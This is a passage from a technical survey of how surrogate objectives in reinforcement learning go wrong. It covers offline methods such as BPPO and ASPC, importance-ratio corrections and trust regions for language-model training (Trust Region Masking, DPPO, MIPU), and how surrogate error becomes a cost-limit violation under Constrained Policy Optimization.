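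Optimisation makes such errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose the log covers 20 states like s1 and records the risky action 10 times in each, and the action now causes harm only one time in five. The chance of ten harmless outcomes in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the risky action will look harmless in about two of the 20 states. If it also has a small benefit, an optimiser will choose it in exactly those states. The average estimate of the harm rate over all 20 states is unbiased, but the estimates for the chosen states are far too low.

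Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe how this selection compounds when an algorithm re-estimates Q from the same log after every policy update. They treat the error ε(s, a) in each step's estimate as an extra reward, and assume for simplicity that it is the same whichever policy the log is used to evaluate. The learned Q-function is then

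Q̂^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ε(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a ].

An error of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1 when γ = 0.99. Each update moves the policy towards states and actions with positive errors, which tend to be larger where data are scarce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this *iterative error exploitation* and distinguish it from *distribution shift*, the loss of useful data as π departs from μ. To separate the two, they took policies from various points in training and learned new Q-functions for them from an independent dataset of the same size. The new Q-functions lacked the original's bias towards overestimation, but their squared error still tended to grow with the distance from μ. Fresh data would therefore remove iterative error exploitation but not distribution shift.

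### Does staying near the data make the surrogate accurate?

Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that offline methods keep the policy close to the data because learned values can be arbitrarily wrong for actions far from the logged ones. For a given pair of policies, the surrogate error is the same offline and online, since it depends only on the two policies and the process. The surrogate is accurate near μ, but it will hold more often offline than online only if offline methods keep the whole policy change small, by a measure that limits the change in the state distribution.

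How near the policy stays depends on the strength of the regularisation. Consider a method that maximises the average Q-value minus α times D_KL(π‖μ). Its best policy is proportional to μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α). Suppose μ chooses between two actions with equal probability and their Q-values differ by 1:

| α | Probability of the better action | D_TV | D_KL(π‖μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
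| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried values of α from 0.03 to 10 and kept the one that scored best in the simulator. At α = 1, the KL divergence between the policy in this example and the data is eleven times TRPO's usual limit for one update. At α = 0.1, the policy is almost deterministic.

The type of distance matters too. TD3+BC penalises the squared difference between the new policy's action and the logged one. Its policy always picks a single action, and the total variation distance between a single action and a continuous distribution is 1, the maximum, however close the action is to the mean. The earlier bounds are then uninformative. A small change in action can still lead to a small change in future states if the process responds smoothly. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan,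 Li and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the total variation distance between the next-state distributions for two actions is at most a constant L_P times the distance between the actions. This is plausible for a noisy process. In a deterministic simulator, two slightly different actions generally lead to two different next states, whose distributions are at distance 1, so no finite L_P satisfies the assumption.

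Some methods also produce policies further from μ than their constraint implies. Blondé and colleagues discuss methods that first compute an ideal policy within a limited KL divergence of the behaviour policy (or another reference policy) and then fit a neural network to it. The fit usually minimises the KL divergence in the direction that penalises missing any action the ideal policy takes. If good actions form two separate clusters, the network may put probability in the gap between them, where there are no data. Minimising it in the other direction would avoid this but is harder to compute, and Blondé and colleagues choose the easier direction.

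π must also stay close to μ in states that the log covers poorly. An average over logged states gives these states little weight, but π may go on to visit them. The longer the horizon, the closer π must stay to μ.

Being that strict is a drawback when the logged behaviour is poor, because a policy that stays near it will also be poor. Blondé and colleagues re-implemented a range of offline methods and found that no method did best on both data from random behaviour and expert data. They attribute this to differences in how strongly the methods assume that the logged behaviour is optimal.

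### One step of improvement or many

An algorithm can avoid the problems of repeated estimation by learning Q^μ, improving the policy once, and stopping. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared this *one-step* design with two others that used the same KL penalty. The *multi-step* design alternated five times between training the policy and re-estimating its Q-function. The *iterative* design updated Q twice for every small update to the policy. All three made 100,000 policy updates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tuned α separately for each design, trained ten seeds, and ran every resulting policy for 100 episodes. The table gives the sum of the average D4RL scores for the cheetah, hopper and walker robots.

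| Source of the log | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-quality policy | 224.5 | 169.7 | 177.0 |
| Medium-quality policy and expert | 306.5 | 271.2 | 284.5 |
| Random policy | 20.8 | 34.1 | 31.1 |

One-step training did better on both kinds of competent data and worse on random data. The gap on random data was wider against the best published iterative methods. One of these scored 35.4 on the cheetah, while no one-step method exceeded 6.9. Brandfonbrener and colleagues then mixed random and medium-quality trajectories for the cheetah and found that one-step training did better with even a surprisingly small share of medium-quality data.

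A small grid world suggests why. One square gives a reward of 1, and the squares along two walls give noisy rewards that average −0.5. When the behaviour policy mixed 20% optimal with 80% random actions, the first improvement step produced the best policy, and later steps moved it towards squares whose rewards were overestimated from the log. Brandfonbrener and colleagues then replaced the optimal 20% with the worst possible actions, so the noisy squares were visited more often. The reward estimates improved, Q^μ carried less information about the good square, and several steps did much better than one. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise notes that multi-step methods can generally find better policies where they suffer less from repeated exploitation of errors.

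One-step training has a clearer theoretical basis than the other two designs, since it maximises the linear surrogate with a penalty for distance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive a guarantee for this approach from Achiam and colleagues' bound, and know of no similar guarantee for the others. But the guarantee does not carry over to the algorithm. The bound requires the exact Q^μ, and its penalty multiplies the average total variation by 2γ/(1 − γ) times g_max, which is 198 × g_max when γ = 0.99. The experiments replace that multiplier with a tuned α. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation using the square root of a KL divergence, but the algorithm penalises the divergence itself, which is much smaller than its square root when the policies are close.

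### Repeated steps with the old advantages

Zhuang and colleagues' algorithm, BPPO, can take many steps without re-estimating Q. It imitates the behaviour policy, estimates that policy's advantages once, and then applies PPO's objective to the logged states. PPO clips the importance ratio between the new policy and the previous one, which removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond 1 ± 2ε in a single update. In BPPO, ε typically starts at 0.25 and shrinks by 4% per step for 200 steps.

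With fixed advantages, every step optimises the same linear surrogate, apart from the clipping. Additional steps let the policy move further from μ but do not make the surrogate more accurate. If an exact KL penalty replaces the clipping, K steps of strength h give the same policy as one step of strength K × h, because each step multiplies the action probabilities by exp(hA^μ).

Shrinking ε does not guarantee that the policy stays close to μ either. If every step moved a ratio to the edge of its range, the ratio could grow by a factor of tens of thousands in total. In the two hopper experiments that Zhuang and colleagues plot, however, the ratios to the imitated behaviour policy stayed within the original range when ε shrank, but could leave it when ε was constant. Training could also collapse if ε was constant or shrank by 10% per step.

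On the nine robot datasets, BPPO's scores totalled 751.0, compared with 555.5 for imitation alone and 698.5 for the best of four earlier methods. On six maze tasks it scored 483.3 against 378.0, although for four of them it began by imitating only successful trajectories. In learning curves for selected tasks, BPPO did better than a version that kept every update close to the imitated policy, with settings tuned separately for each. It also did clearly better than versions that re-estimated Q after each step. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to being able to estimate A^μ more accurately, even though it is the wrong advantage for later policies. Here, accepting a larger surrogate error in exchange for a smaller estimation error seems to have been worthwhile.

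The paper claims more than this, namely that a fixed log can improve the policy *monotonically*, without ever making it worse. Its bound on the gain from π_k to π subtracts three penalties. Each multiplies the largest distance between π_k and π in any state by one of the following:

- the average distance between π_k and π,
- the average distance between π_k and the imitated policy,
- a measure of mismatch between the imitated policy and the log.

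The last two terms do not depend on π, and Zhuang and colleagues treat them as constants that the optimiser can ignore. But each constant is multiplied by the size of the step, so the penalty shrinks only as fast as the predicted gain, and a smaller step does not necessarily make the guarantee positive. If μ is stochastic, the mismatch term is above zero even with a perfect imitation of μ and unlimited logged data, because the proof treats the log as a deterministic policy.

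The printed coefficients are also too small for long horizons. In the earlier process, one risk leads permanently to a state where each further risk reduces the reward by 1. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.001, the true loss is 0.0090, but the printed bound is only 0.0004. Multiplying the penalty by the missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) raises the bound to 0.040, in line with the earlier bounds.

BPPO's pseudocode accepts a new policy π only if J(π) exceeds J(π_k). Logged data do not contain these values, and a hospital could not obtain them by trying both policies on patients.

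### Longer chains and adaptive constraints

Each chain of policies in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, described earlier, divides a combined strength T equally between its stages. A chain is not always equivalent to one longer step when the objective is curved or the penalty is a squared distance. In one quadratic example, two steps lead from (1, 1) to (1/4, 1/9), but a single step that reaches 1/4 in the first coordinate reaches only 1/7 in the second.

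The experiments used four seeds and 18 values of T. The table shows average scores for ordinary TD3+BC, which has one stage, and for a four-stage chain.

| T | One stage | Four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The chain's advantage is largest in the middle range, at 38 points. About 29 of those points come from the first policy, since the final policy scored 9.1 points above it. The first policy uses only a quarter of T, which keeps it closer to the data, and it also supplies the actions from which the algorithm learns its Q-function. A control experiment kept every later policy near the first one instead of its immediate predecessor. Compared with this control, re-centring on each predecessor lowered the average by 0.7 points, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. The results therefore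 support learning Q from a cautious policy more clearly than they support re-centring.

The paper's improvement guarantee covers a fixed Q-function averaged over the logged states. It allows for errors in Q and for imperfect optimisation, but not for the change in state distribution from d^μ to d^π. The Q-function also kept changing during the TD3+BC experiments.

Tan and colleagues adjust the strength of the constraint during training without changing the number of stages. Their method, ASPC, starts from TD3+BC, whose objective weighs the learned Q-value against imitation of the logged actions. At intervals, ASPC tries a policy update, checks how it affects both terms, and adjusts their relative weight accordingly. It penalises abrupt changes in the average Q-value. It also penalises changes in the imitation error, more heavily when Q is changing quickly or the policy is already far from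 the data. With the same settings for 39 D4RL datasets, ASPC outperformed methods tuned separately for each dataset, and Tan and colleagues report an average improvement of 35% over their baseline.

Adjusting the constraint automatically is useful where nobody can tune it by trial. ASPC's guarantee has the form

J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × (ΔQ − Φ),

where ΔQ is the gain in Q-value and Φ grows with both the change in the imitation error and its largest value. An update cannot reduce the policy's value if ΔQ is at least Φ. The theorem covers an idealised update that satisfies this condition, while the algorithm only adds penalties that push towards it. Checking the condition would also require constants for how sharply the process and the Q-function respond to a change in action, and in rarely logged states the data say little about either.

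## Training language models on previously sampled responses

Reinforcement learning for language models also uses the linear surrogate, because the responses it learns from come from an older or numerically different copy of the model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. In the simplest case, a checker scores only the finished response, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, and rewards are not discounted.

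### From a product to a sum

Let π be the model in training and μ the copy that wrote the responses. The probability of a response with H tokens is the product of its token probabilities, so the exact importance weight is again a product of ratios, ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_H. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, avoid this weight because its range and variance are too large. They write each ratio as 1 + δ_t and multiply out:

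Π_t (1 + δ_t) = 1 + Σ_t δ_t + Σ_{i<j} δ_i δ_j + …

They argue that if every δ_t is small, the products of two or more δs are negligible, which leaves 1 + Σ_t δ_t. The linear surrogate gives this weight to a reward at the end of a process. Zheng and colleagues' objective multiplies the reward by Σ_t ρ_t instead, but the difference does not depend on π, so the gradient is the same. The omitted products δ_i δ_j correspond to the second-order term of the Taylor expansion described earlier.

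When a response has many tokens, the sum form can be inaccurate even if the change at each token is small. For a response of 1,000 tokens with δ_t = 0.001 throughout, the product ∏(1 + δ_t) is 2.72 and the sum form 1 + ∑δ_t gives 2.00. With δ_t = 0.01, the product is about 21,000 and the sum form gives 11.

Few responses have changes that all share the same sign. At every token, δ_t averages to zero under μ, so increases and decreases tend to offset each other. In a 1,000-token response where δ_t is 0.01 at 516 tokens and −0.01 at the other 484, the product is 1.31 and the sum form is 1.32. The surrogate error is the average, over all responses, of the reward times the difference between the product and the sum form, so a few responses with extreme products can account for most of it.

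### How this differs from a fixed log

Each batch of responses is a fixed log only for a short time. In Zheng and colleagues' training loop, the model writes a batch, the training software splits it into N parts and makes one update with each, and the updated model writes the next batch. With N = 8, the last update uses responses from a policy seven updates old. As with TRPO, the next batch can reveal a bad update because it comes from the updated model. The system can also record μ's token probabilities as it samples, which removes the need to estimate them.

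Even new responses don't come from exactly the policy in training, however. Most systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate text quickly and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. The two engines differ in numerical precision and in the order in which they add numbers, so they assign slightly different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. Zheng and colleagues therefore split each ratio into two factors:

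π/μ = (π_old/μ) × (π/π_old).

Here μ is the model as the inference engine runs it, and π_old is the same model in the training engine. The first factor is the *training–inference mismatch*. The second is *staleness*, which results from updating the model after the responses were sampled.

Mismatch can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its subnetworks ("experts") for each token, because a tiny numerical difference can change which experts it uses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token whose probability is 0.9 in the inference engine and 0.001 in the training engine. The paper puts the importance ratio at about 900, but by its own definition the ratio is the inverse, about 0.001. Either value is far outside the range where δ_t is small.

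### The Qwen experiments

Zheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 maths problems. They tested it on 90 competition problems, sampling 32 responses to each. They ran inference with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit numbers to make the mismatch between the two large. Their baseline, MiniRL, uses the token-level objective with a form of PPO's clipping that drops individual tokens from the gradient.

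They first made only one update per batch, so that mismatch was the only difference between the policies:

- The plain token-level objective gave the best scores and the most stable training.
- Without the importance ratio that corrects for mismatch, training soon collapsed.
- Dividing each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an objective works well when it is a valid first-order approximation. The results support correcting each token's own ratio, but they do not show that the products of δs are negligible, because all three versions omit them. Dividing by length changes the objective even when there is no mismatch.

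The tests with stale responses used two, four and eight updates per batch. They also included *routing replay*, which makes the model reuse previously chosen experts during an update. One version replays the training engine's choices for the old policy, and the other replays the inference engine's. With two or four updates, training collapsed early if either clipping or replay was missing. Replaying the training engine's choices worked better with two updates per batch, but with four or eight, training stayed stable only with the inference engine's choices.

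Routing replay reduces the mismatch between π and μ, but it also changes π, because the model would normally choose its own experts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest that it outweighs the benefit when responses are nearly fresh. In the runs with one update per batch, replay reduced the mismatch without improving the scores.

### Error bounds for long responses

The general error bound for a process with H steps, 2H(H − 1) × A_max × D_max², grows with the square of the response length. If the reward is between 0 and 1, A_max is at most 1. Let k be the largest KL divergence D_KL(μ‖π) at any token. By Pinsker's inequality, D_max² is at most k/2, so the bound becomes H(H − 1) × k. For 4,096 tokens and k = 0.0001, the bound is about 1,677.

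Li and colleagues reduce this by finding a better limit on how far the two policies' partial responses can drift apart. The classical proof adds D_max for every token. But the KL divergence between the partial responses before token t is the sum of the average divergences at the earlier tokens, so it is at most (t − 1)k. Applying Pinsker's inequality once to this total gives

total variation before token t ≤ √( (t − 1)k/2 ),

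which grows only with the square root of t. The average advantage of π's choices at any token is at most 2√(k/2), so token t adds at most 2k√(t − 1) to the error. The sum over all tokens is at most (4/3) × H^{3/2} × k, or 35.0 in the example.

Another of their bounds uses the fact that the distributions over partial responses cannot differ more than the distributions over whole responses. If K is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses, the error is at most 2H√(kK). Similarly, the error is at most 4H × D_max × D_resp, where D_resp is the total variation distance between the same two distributions.

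| Bound | Growth with length | From KL divergences | With smaller total variation distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | H² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Pinsker's inequality on partial responses | H^{3/2} | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Distance between whole responses | H | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The figures in the last row depend on extra assumptions. The 8.2 is based on K = 0.01. K would be 0.41 if every token had the largest divergence, 0.0001, so the average divergence must be about 41 times smaller than that. The 4.1 is based on D_max = 0.005 and D_resp = 0.05, both smaller than the bounds given by Pinsker's inequality alone.

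Even 4.1 is more than four times the full range of the reward. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their guarantee of improvement as non-vacuous. The guarantee is that π is better than μ if the surrogate's predicted gain exceeds the bound. But if D_resp is 0.05, as in their example, the average of a reward between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 0.05. The surrogate would therefore have to predict a gain above 4.1 to guarantee an improvement of at most 0.05.

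An accurate surrogate can meet the condition only if the bound is smaller than D_resp. For the bound 4H × D_max × D_resp, this requires 4H × D_max < 1. With 4,096 tokens, D_max would have to be below about 0.00006, roughly 80 times smaller than the assumed 0.005. The condition is easier to meet for short responses. If only k = 0.0001 is known, the classical bound is below 1 for up to 100 tokens and the H^{3/2} bound for up to 383. The new bounds are an improvement, but they do not certify training on long responses at the divergences in the example.

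### Trust Region Masking

All of Li and colleagues' bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which can be large even when the average is small. Their method, Trust Region Masking, computes the KL divergence at every token of each sampled response. If the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold, the whole response contributes nothing to the gradient. This needs no extra sampling, because the system already stores the inference engine's probabilities and computes the training engine's during the update.

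The guarantee requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every context the model could reach, while the test covers only the sampled responses. Li and colleagues state that the mask removes nothing if the condition holds in every context, and that their bound does not apply if it fails. They therefore recommend the acceptance rate as a diagnostic and suggest keeping it above 70%. But a single rejected response disproves the condition, so an acceptance rate of 70% cannot support the guarantee. They criticise token-level masks for leaving the two policies unchanged, but masking whole responses leaves them unchanged too.

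They also state a guarantee that does not require the condition to hold everywhere. Let r be the share of responses rejected, and let B be a bound on the surrogate error for the accepted ones. The policy improves if the gain predicted from accepted responses exceeds B + r + D_resp. The predicted gain can never exceed this threshold, because the true gain from accepted responses is at most D_resp and the prediction differs from it by at most B, so the prediction is at most B + D_resp.

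Masking may still help in practice by removing responses with extreme ratios, which make the gradient noisy. Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base on a public set of maths problems and evaluating it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They used separate software engines for inference and training, and tracked how far the two engines' average log-probabilities for a response differed.

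Training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with importance ratios alone. Masking kept the gap between the engines bounded and the scores rising, with a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest token divergence or 0.001 on a response's average divergence. With the thresholds doubled, neither test worked alone, but the two together did. These thresholds are much looser than the theory requires. If it is known only that no token's divergence exceeds 0.05, the paper's best bound for a 4,096-token response is about 2,600. The experiments therefore support masking as a way to stabilise training, but the theoretical guarantee does not explain why it works.

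Masking is also biased against long responses. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token response avoids being masked 90% of the time and a 4,096-token response 66% of the time. Li and colleagues propose variants that average the ratio changes over the response, which removes most of this bias but no longer limits the largest divergence.

### Which distance, and from which policy?

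PPO measures how much the policy has changed by the importance ratio of the sampled token. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this ratio is a poor measure for a vocabulary with many rare tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which PPO would clip, although the probability has risen by less than one percentage point. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 19 points, but PPO would not clip it because the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

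DPPO uses the change in probability instead. It drops a token from the gradient if the estimated divergence at that token exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. The simplest version estimates total variation as the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. This estimate is a lower bound on the true distance, so it can miss changes among the other tokens. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well.

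Qi and colleagues also tested which policy the trust region should surround. MiniRL clips the change from π_old, the training engine's version of the old policy, so it limits staleness but not mismatch. If mismatch has already multiplied a token's probability by 1.5 and an update multiplies it by 1.2, MiniRL's clipping test uses only the 1.2, although the full ratio is 1.8. The surrogate error depends on the distance from μ, the inference engine's policy, which favours centring the trust region there.

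In this test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. DPPO came close, while MiniRL and methods with no trust region collapsed. DPPO also collapsed when it measured distance from π_old instead of μ. Comparing the two versions of DPPO is the most informative because only the reference policy changed.

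Qi and colleagues ran a further experiment to find the updates that caused the collapse. They started from an unstable method and blocked only those updates that had lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a response with a below-average reward. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates, but blocking them stabilised training. Blocking only decreases of at least 0.8 did not stabilise it.

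In larger runs, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 maths problems, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO and CISPO, another variant of PPO. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO without routing replay did better than those methods with it. Zheng and colleagues had found replay necessary for stable training on stale responses, but they had measured the trust region from π_old.

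The theory behind DPPO is weaker than the experiments. Qi and colleagues add a bound that does not grow with the square of the response length. They show that the true gain is at least the predicted gain minus 4 × R_max × S, where R_max is the largest absolute reward and S is the sum over tokens of the average total variation distance. However, the predicted gain is at most 2 × R_max × S, so this lower limit is never positive. The bound therefore limits how much worse the new policy can be, but cannot guarantee that it is better.

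Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, try to predict harmful updates before making them. Their method, CAPO, estimates how sharply the objective and the policy will curve along the proposed step, and leaves out tokens that contribute to an abrupt change. It considers only the model's last layer to keep the calculation manageable. They report that CAPO rejected fewer than 8% of tokens and needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO run with its usual, more cautious settings. But their formula for the objective's curvature sums separate terms for each token, with no products between tokens. CAPO can therefore detect the surrogate's curvature in the parameters, but not the effect of the missing δ_i δ_j terms.

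### Improving the policy in use

Because of mismatch, a better model in the training engine may not be better in the inference engine, which is where people use it. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, therefore make the inference engine's policy the target. Let μ_k and π_k be the versions of the model in the inference and training engines after k updates. Then

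J(μ_{k+1}) − J(μ_k) = [ J(μ_{k+1}) − J(π_{k+1}) ] + [ J(π_{k+1}) − J(μ_k) ].

The MIPU method starts by improving the second bracket with a surrogate that weights each response to correct for mismatch, up to a maximum weight. It then copies the updated model to the inference engine, samples responses to validation problems, and uses them to estimate the first bracket. If the estimate is too far below zero, MIPU undoes the update.

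An offline method could not run this check, because it requires new responses from the updated policy. The estimate is rough because it replaces the product of a response's ratios with their geometric mean. For 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.001, that gives a weight of 1.001 instead of 2.72. The test also compares the two engines after the update, so it can accept an update that made both versions worse. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that MIPU does not guarantee improvement. They already sample and score validation responses, so they could also compare the average reward with that of the previous inference policy, although detecting a small gain would require many samples.

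Two Qwen3 models were trained with 8-bit inference and evaluated on five sets of maths problems. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.42 | 50.86 |
| Filtering out responses with extreme mismatch | 63.42 | 51.73 |
| Reducing the learning rate | 65.66 | 52.23 |
| MIPU | 66.71 | 53.97 |

MIPU was also the only one of the four whose performance did not collapse or fall sharply later in training. On the larger model, the corrected surrogate alone scored 65.36, and the acceptance test alone scored 62.81, below ordinary GRPO. The test prevented collapse but could not supply better updates. In one comparison, training stayed stable when the test undid 53.5% of updates but collapsed when 67.0% were undone at random, so the test was doing more than slowing training down.

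The four main proposals differ in what they measure and in how much they discard:

| Method | What it checks | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRL | Sampled token's ratio to the old training policy | The token's gradient |
| DPPO | Estimated divergence from the inference policy at the token | The token's gradient |
| Trust Region Masking | Largest or average divergence from the inference policy in a response | The whole response |
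| MIPU | Estimated gap in value between the two engines after the update | The whole update |

The evidence does not yet show which design is best. For example, Qi et al. found that capping large importance ratios made training collapse sooner, but Zheng et al. and Liang et al. both capped them in their stable runs. The studies also used different models, numerical precision and trust regions.

### Coding over several turns

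When a model writes a program, receives the test results and tries again, its earlier attempts become part of the state. COBALT (2026) uses offline trajectories to train models for such multi-turn coding, treating each turn as a one-step problem. The logged conversation up to that turn is the starting state, and the next program is the action.

Sampling new responses from the current model removes part of the surrogate error. If the model writes a complete new program for a logged conversation and a checker scores it, the average score is an unbiased estimate of the model's success from that point. This estimate requires no importance ratios, however long the program is. But the conversations still come from the log, and they may differ from those the model would produce if it handled every turn itself.

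Suppose 80% of the failed first programs in the log have simple errors and 20% have deep ones. The trained model repairs 90% of simple errors and 20% of deep ones, so it succeeds on 76% of the logged conversations. But it has also learned to avoid simple errors in its first attempt, so only 30% of its own failures are simple and 70% are deep. Its repair rate in use is then 41%. The rate is lower because the remaining failures are harder to repair, even though the model is no worse at repairing either kind of error.

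Treating turns separately can also undervalue a useful failure. A first program that fails but reveals the cause of an error may make the second attempt much more likely to succeed. A reward for the first program alone would leave out this benefit, which the advantage in the linear surrogate includes.

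## How surrogate error becomes a constraint violation

An optimiser with a cost limit searches for the highest-reward policy among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If the surrogate underestimates the cost of some of these policies, the optimiser may choose one whose true cost exceeds the limit.

### The two-step example with a limit

In the example with two risky steps, harm requires both risky actions, so the true expected cost is p1 × p2. The log comes from a policy that takes each risk with probability 0.1. Now suppose that the cost limit d is 0.1, that the new policy takes both risks with the same probability p, and that the reward rises with p. The earlier formula for the surrogate cost then simplifies to

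L_C = 0.2p − 0.01,

which is within the limit up to p = 0.55. The optimiser therefore chooses p = 0.55, where the true cost is 0.55² = 0.3025, three times the limit. The highest p that really meets the limit is √0.1, or about 0.316.

Most of the policies that the surrogate permits are safe. If we picked p at random between 0 and 0.55, the true cost would be within the limit 57% of the time. The optimiser picks none of these safe policies, because the reward is highest at the edge of the permitted range. There is also no room for error at the edge, as a simple rearrangement shows:

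J_C(π) − d = [ J_C(π) − L_C(π) ] − [ d − L_C(π) ].

The first bracket is the surrogate error and the second is the slack that the surrogate predicts under the limit. At p = 0.55, the second bracket is zero, so the whole surrogate error of 0.45² = 0.2025 becomes a constraint violation.

If the two probabilities can differ, the surrogate permits any policy with p1 + p2 ≤ 1.1. The policy (1, 0.1) is on the boundary and has a true cost of exactly 0.1, because the surrogate is exact when only one step changes. The policy (0.55, 0.55) has the highest true cost on the boundary. The reward determines which of them the optimiser chooses.

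Overestimating the cost is less harmful than underestimating it. In the variant where a single risky action is enough to cause harm, the surrogate is too high when both risks rise. With a limit of 0.5, it permits p only up to 0.272, where the true cost is 0.470, so the chosen policy meets the limit but earns slightly less reward than it could. Across many problems, the average surrogate error could therefore be zero even if the chosen policies often broke their limits.

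Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve the problem either. In the original example, the surrogate predicts a cost of exactly zero at p = 0.05, but the true cost is 0.0025.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends TRPO to problems with cost limits. It builds both surrogates at the current policy π_k, which has just collected the data, and aims to solve

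maximise L(π) subject to L_C(π) ≤ d and average D_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ.

Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter update that adds an upper bound on the surrogate error to the predicted cost. This guarantees that the new policy meets the limit. They judged that the update's steps would be too small when γ is close to 1, so they replaced the added term with a trust region.

Like TRPO, CPO solves a simpler problem, in which both surrogates are linear in the policy's parameters. Let Δ again be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of L, and H the matrix that approximates the KL divergence. Let b be the gradient of L_C, and let c = J_C(π_k) − d, which is negative when the current policy is within its limit. The problem becomes

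maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit is a flat plane with the permitted steps on one side. The smallest value of ΔᵀHΔ at which a step reaches the plane is c²/s, where s = bᵀH⁻¹b. The plane therefore crosses the ellipsoid if c²/s is less than 2δ. CPO's step depends on where the plane lies:

- If the plane misses the ellipsoid and c is negative, every step in the trust region meets the linearised limit, and CPO takes the ordinary TRPO step.
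- If the plane crosses the ellipsoid, the step is Δ = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ. The multiplier ν determines how far the step turns away from higher cost, and λ sets its length.
- If the plane misses the ellipsoid and c is positive, no step in the trust region meets the linearised limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a *recovery step*, Δ = −√(2δ/s) × H⁻¹b, which lowers the linearised cost as far as the trust region allows.

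Ignoring reward during recovery can have a lasting effect. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) analyse a problem with a cost limit of zero, where a first action leads to a state that is dangerous only if a second risky action follows. The best policy always takes the first action and never the second. CPO's idealised updates can never raise the probability of the first action, because doing so would raise the cost while the second action has any probability. The policy therefore never earns the full reward, although a zero-cost policy could.

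After computing a step, CPO runs a line search, which shortens the step until it passes a set of tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as checks on the local approximations of reward and cost. In OmniSafe, a software library that includes CPO, the line search recomputes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence from the batch that produced the step. It accepts a divergence of up to 1.5 times the target. If the current policy is within the cost limit, the surrogate cost may rise as far as the limit. If the current policy is over the limit, the surrogate cost must not rise but need not fall, so the accepted policy may still be over the limit.

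### What new data correct

CPO runs each new policy, so the next batch of data gives a new estimate of the true cost. If the last update broke the limit, c becomes positive and the next update has to bring the cost down.

In the two-step example, a surrogate built at probability p_k permits p up to (0.1 + p_k²)/(2p_k). Repeating this update with new data is Newton's method for finding √0.1, so the policy quickly approaches the true limit. The table shows the true cost after each update, assuming exact measurements. "Small steps" limits the KL divergence from the previous policy to 0.01 at each decision, while "large steps" has no trust region.

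| Update | Large steps, original data | Large steps, new data | Small steps, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.303 | 0.134 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

With small steps and new data, the cost exceeds the limit by only about 0.001, at the fourth update. As in the earlier example of four small steps, the small excess depends on the new data, because an offline method that kept the original surrogate would still end up at p = 0.55.

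New data reveal a violation only after the policy has caused it. With large steps, the first new policy causes harm in 30% of its episodes before CPO can correct it. An offline method cannot make this correction before deployment, and the deployed policy may then keep violating the constraint until someone notices.

### The worst-case violation

Achiam and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far one CPO update can exceed d. The argument is the same as for their TRPO guarantee, with costs in place of rewards. The update keeps L_C(π) at or below d, and the KL limit bounds the surrogate error, so

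J_C(π) − d ≤ √(2δ) × γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

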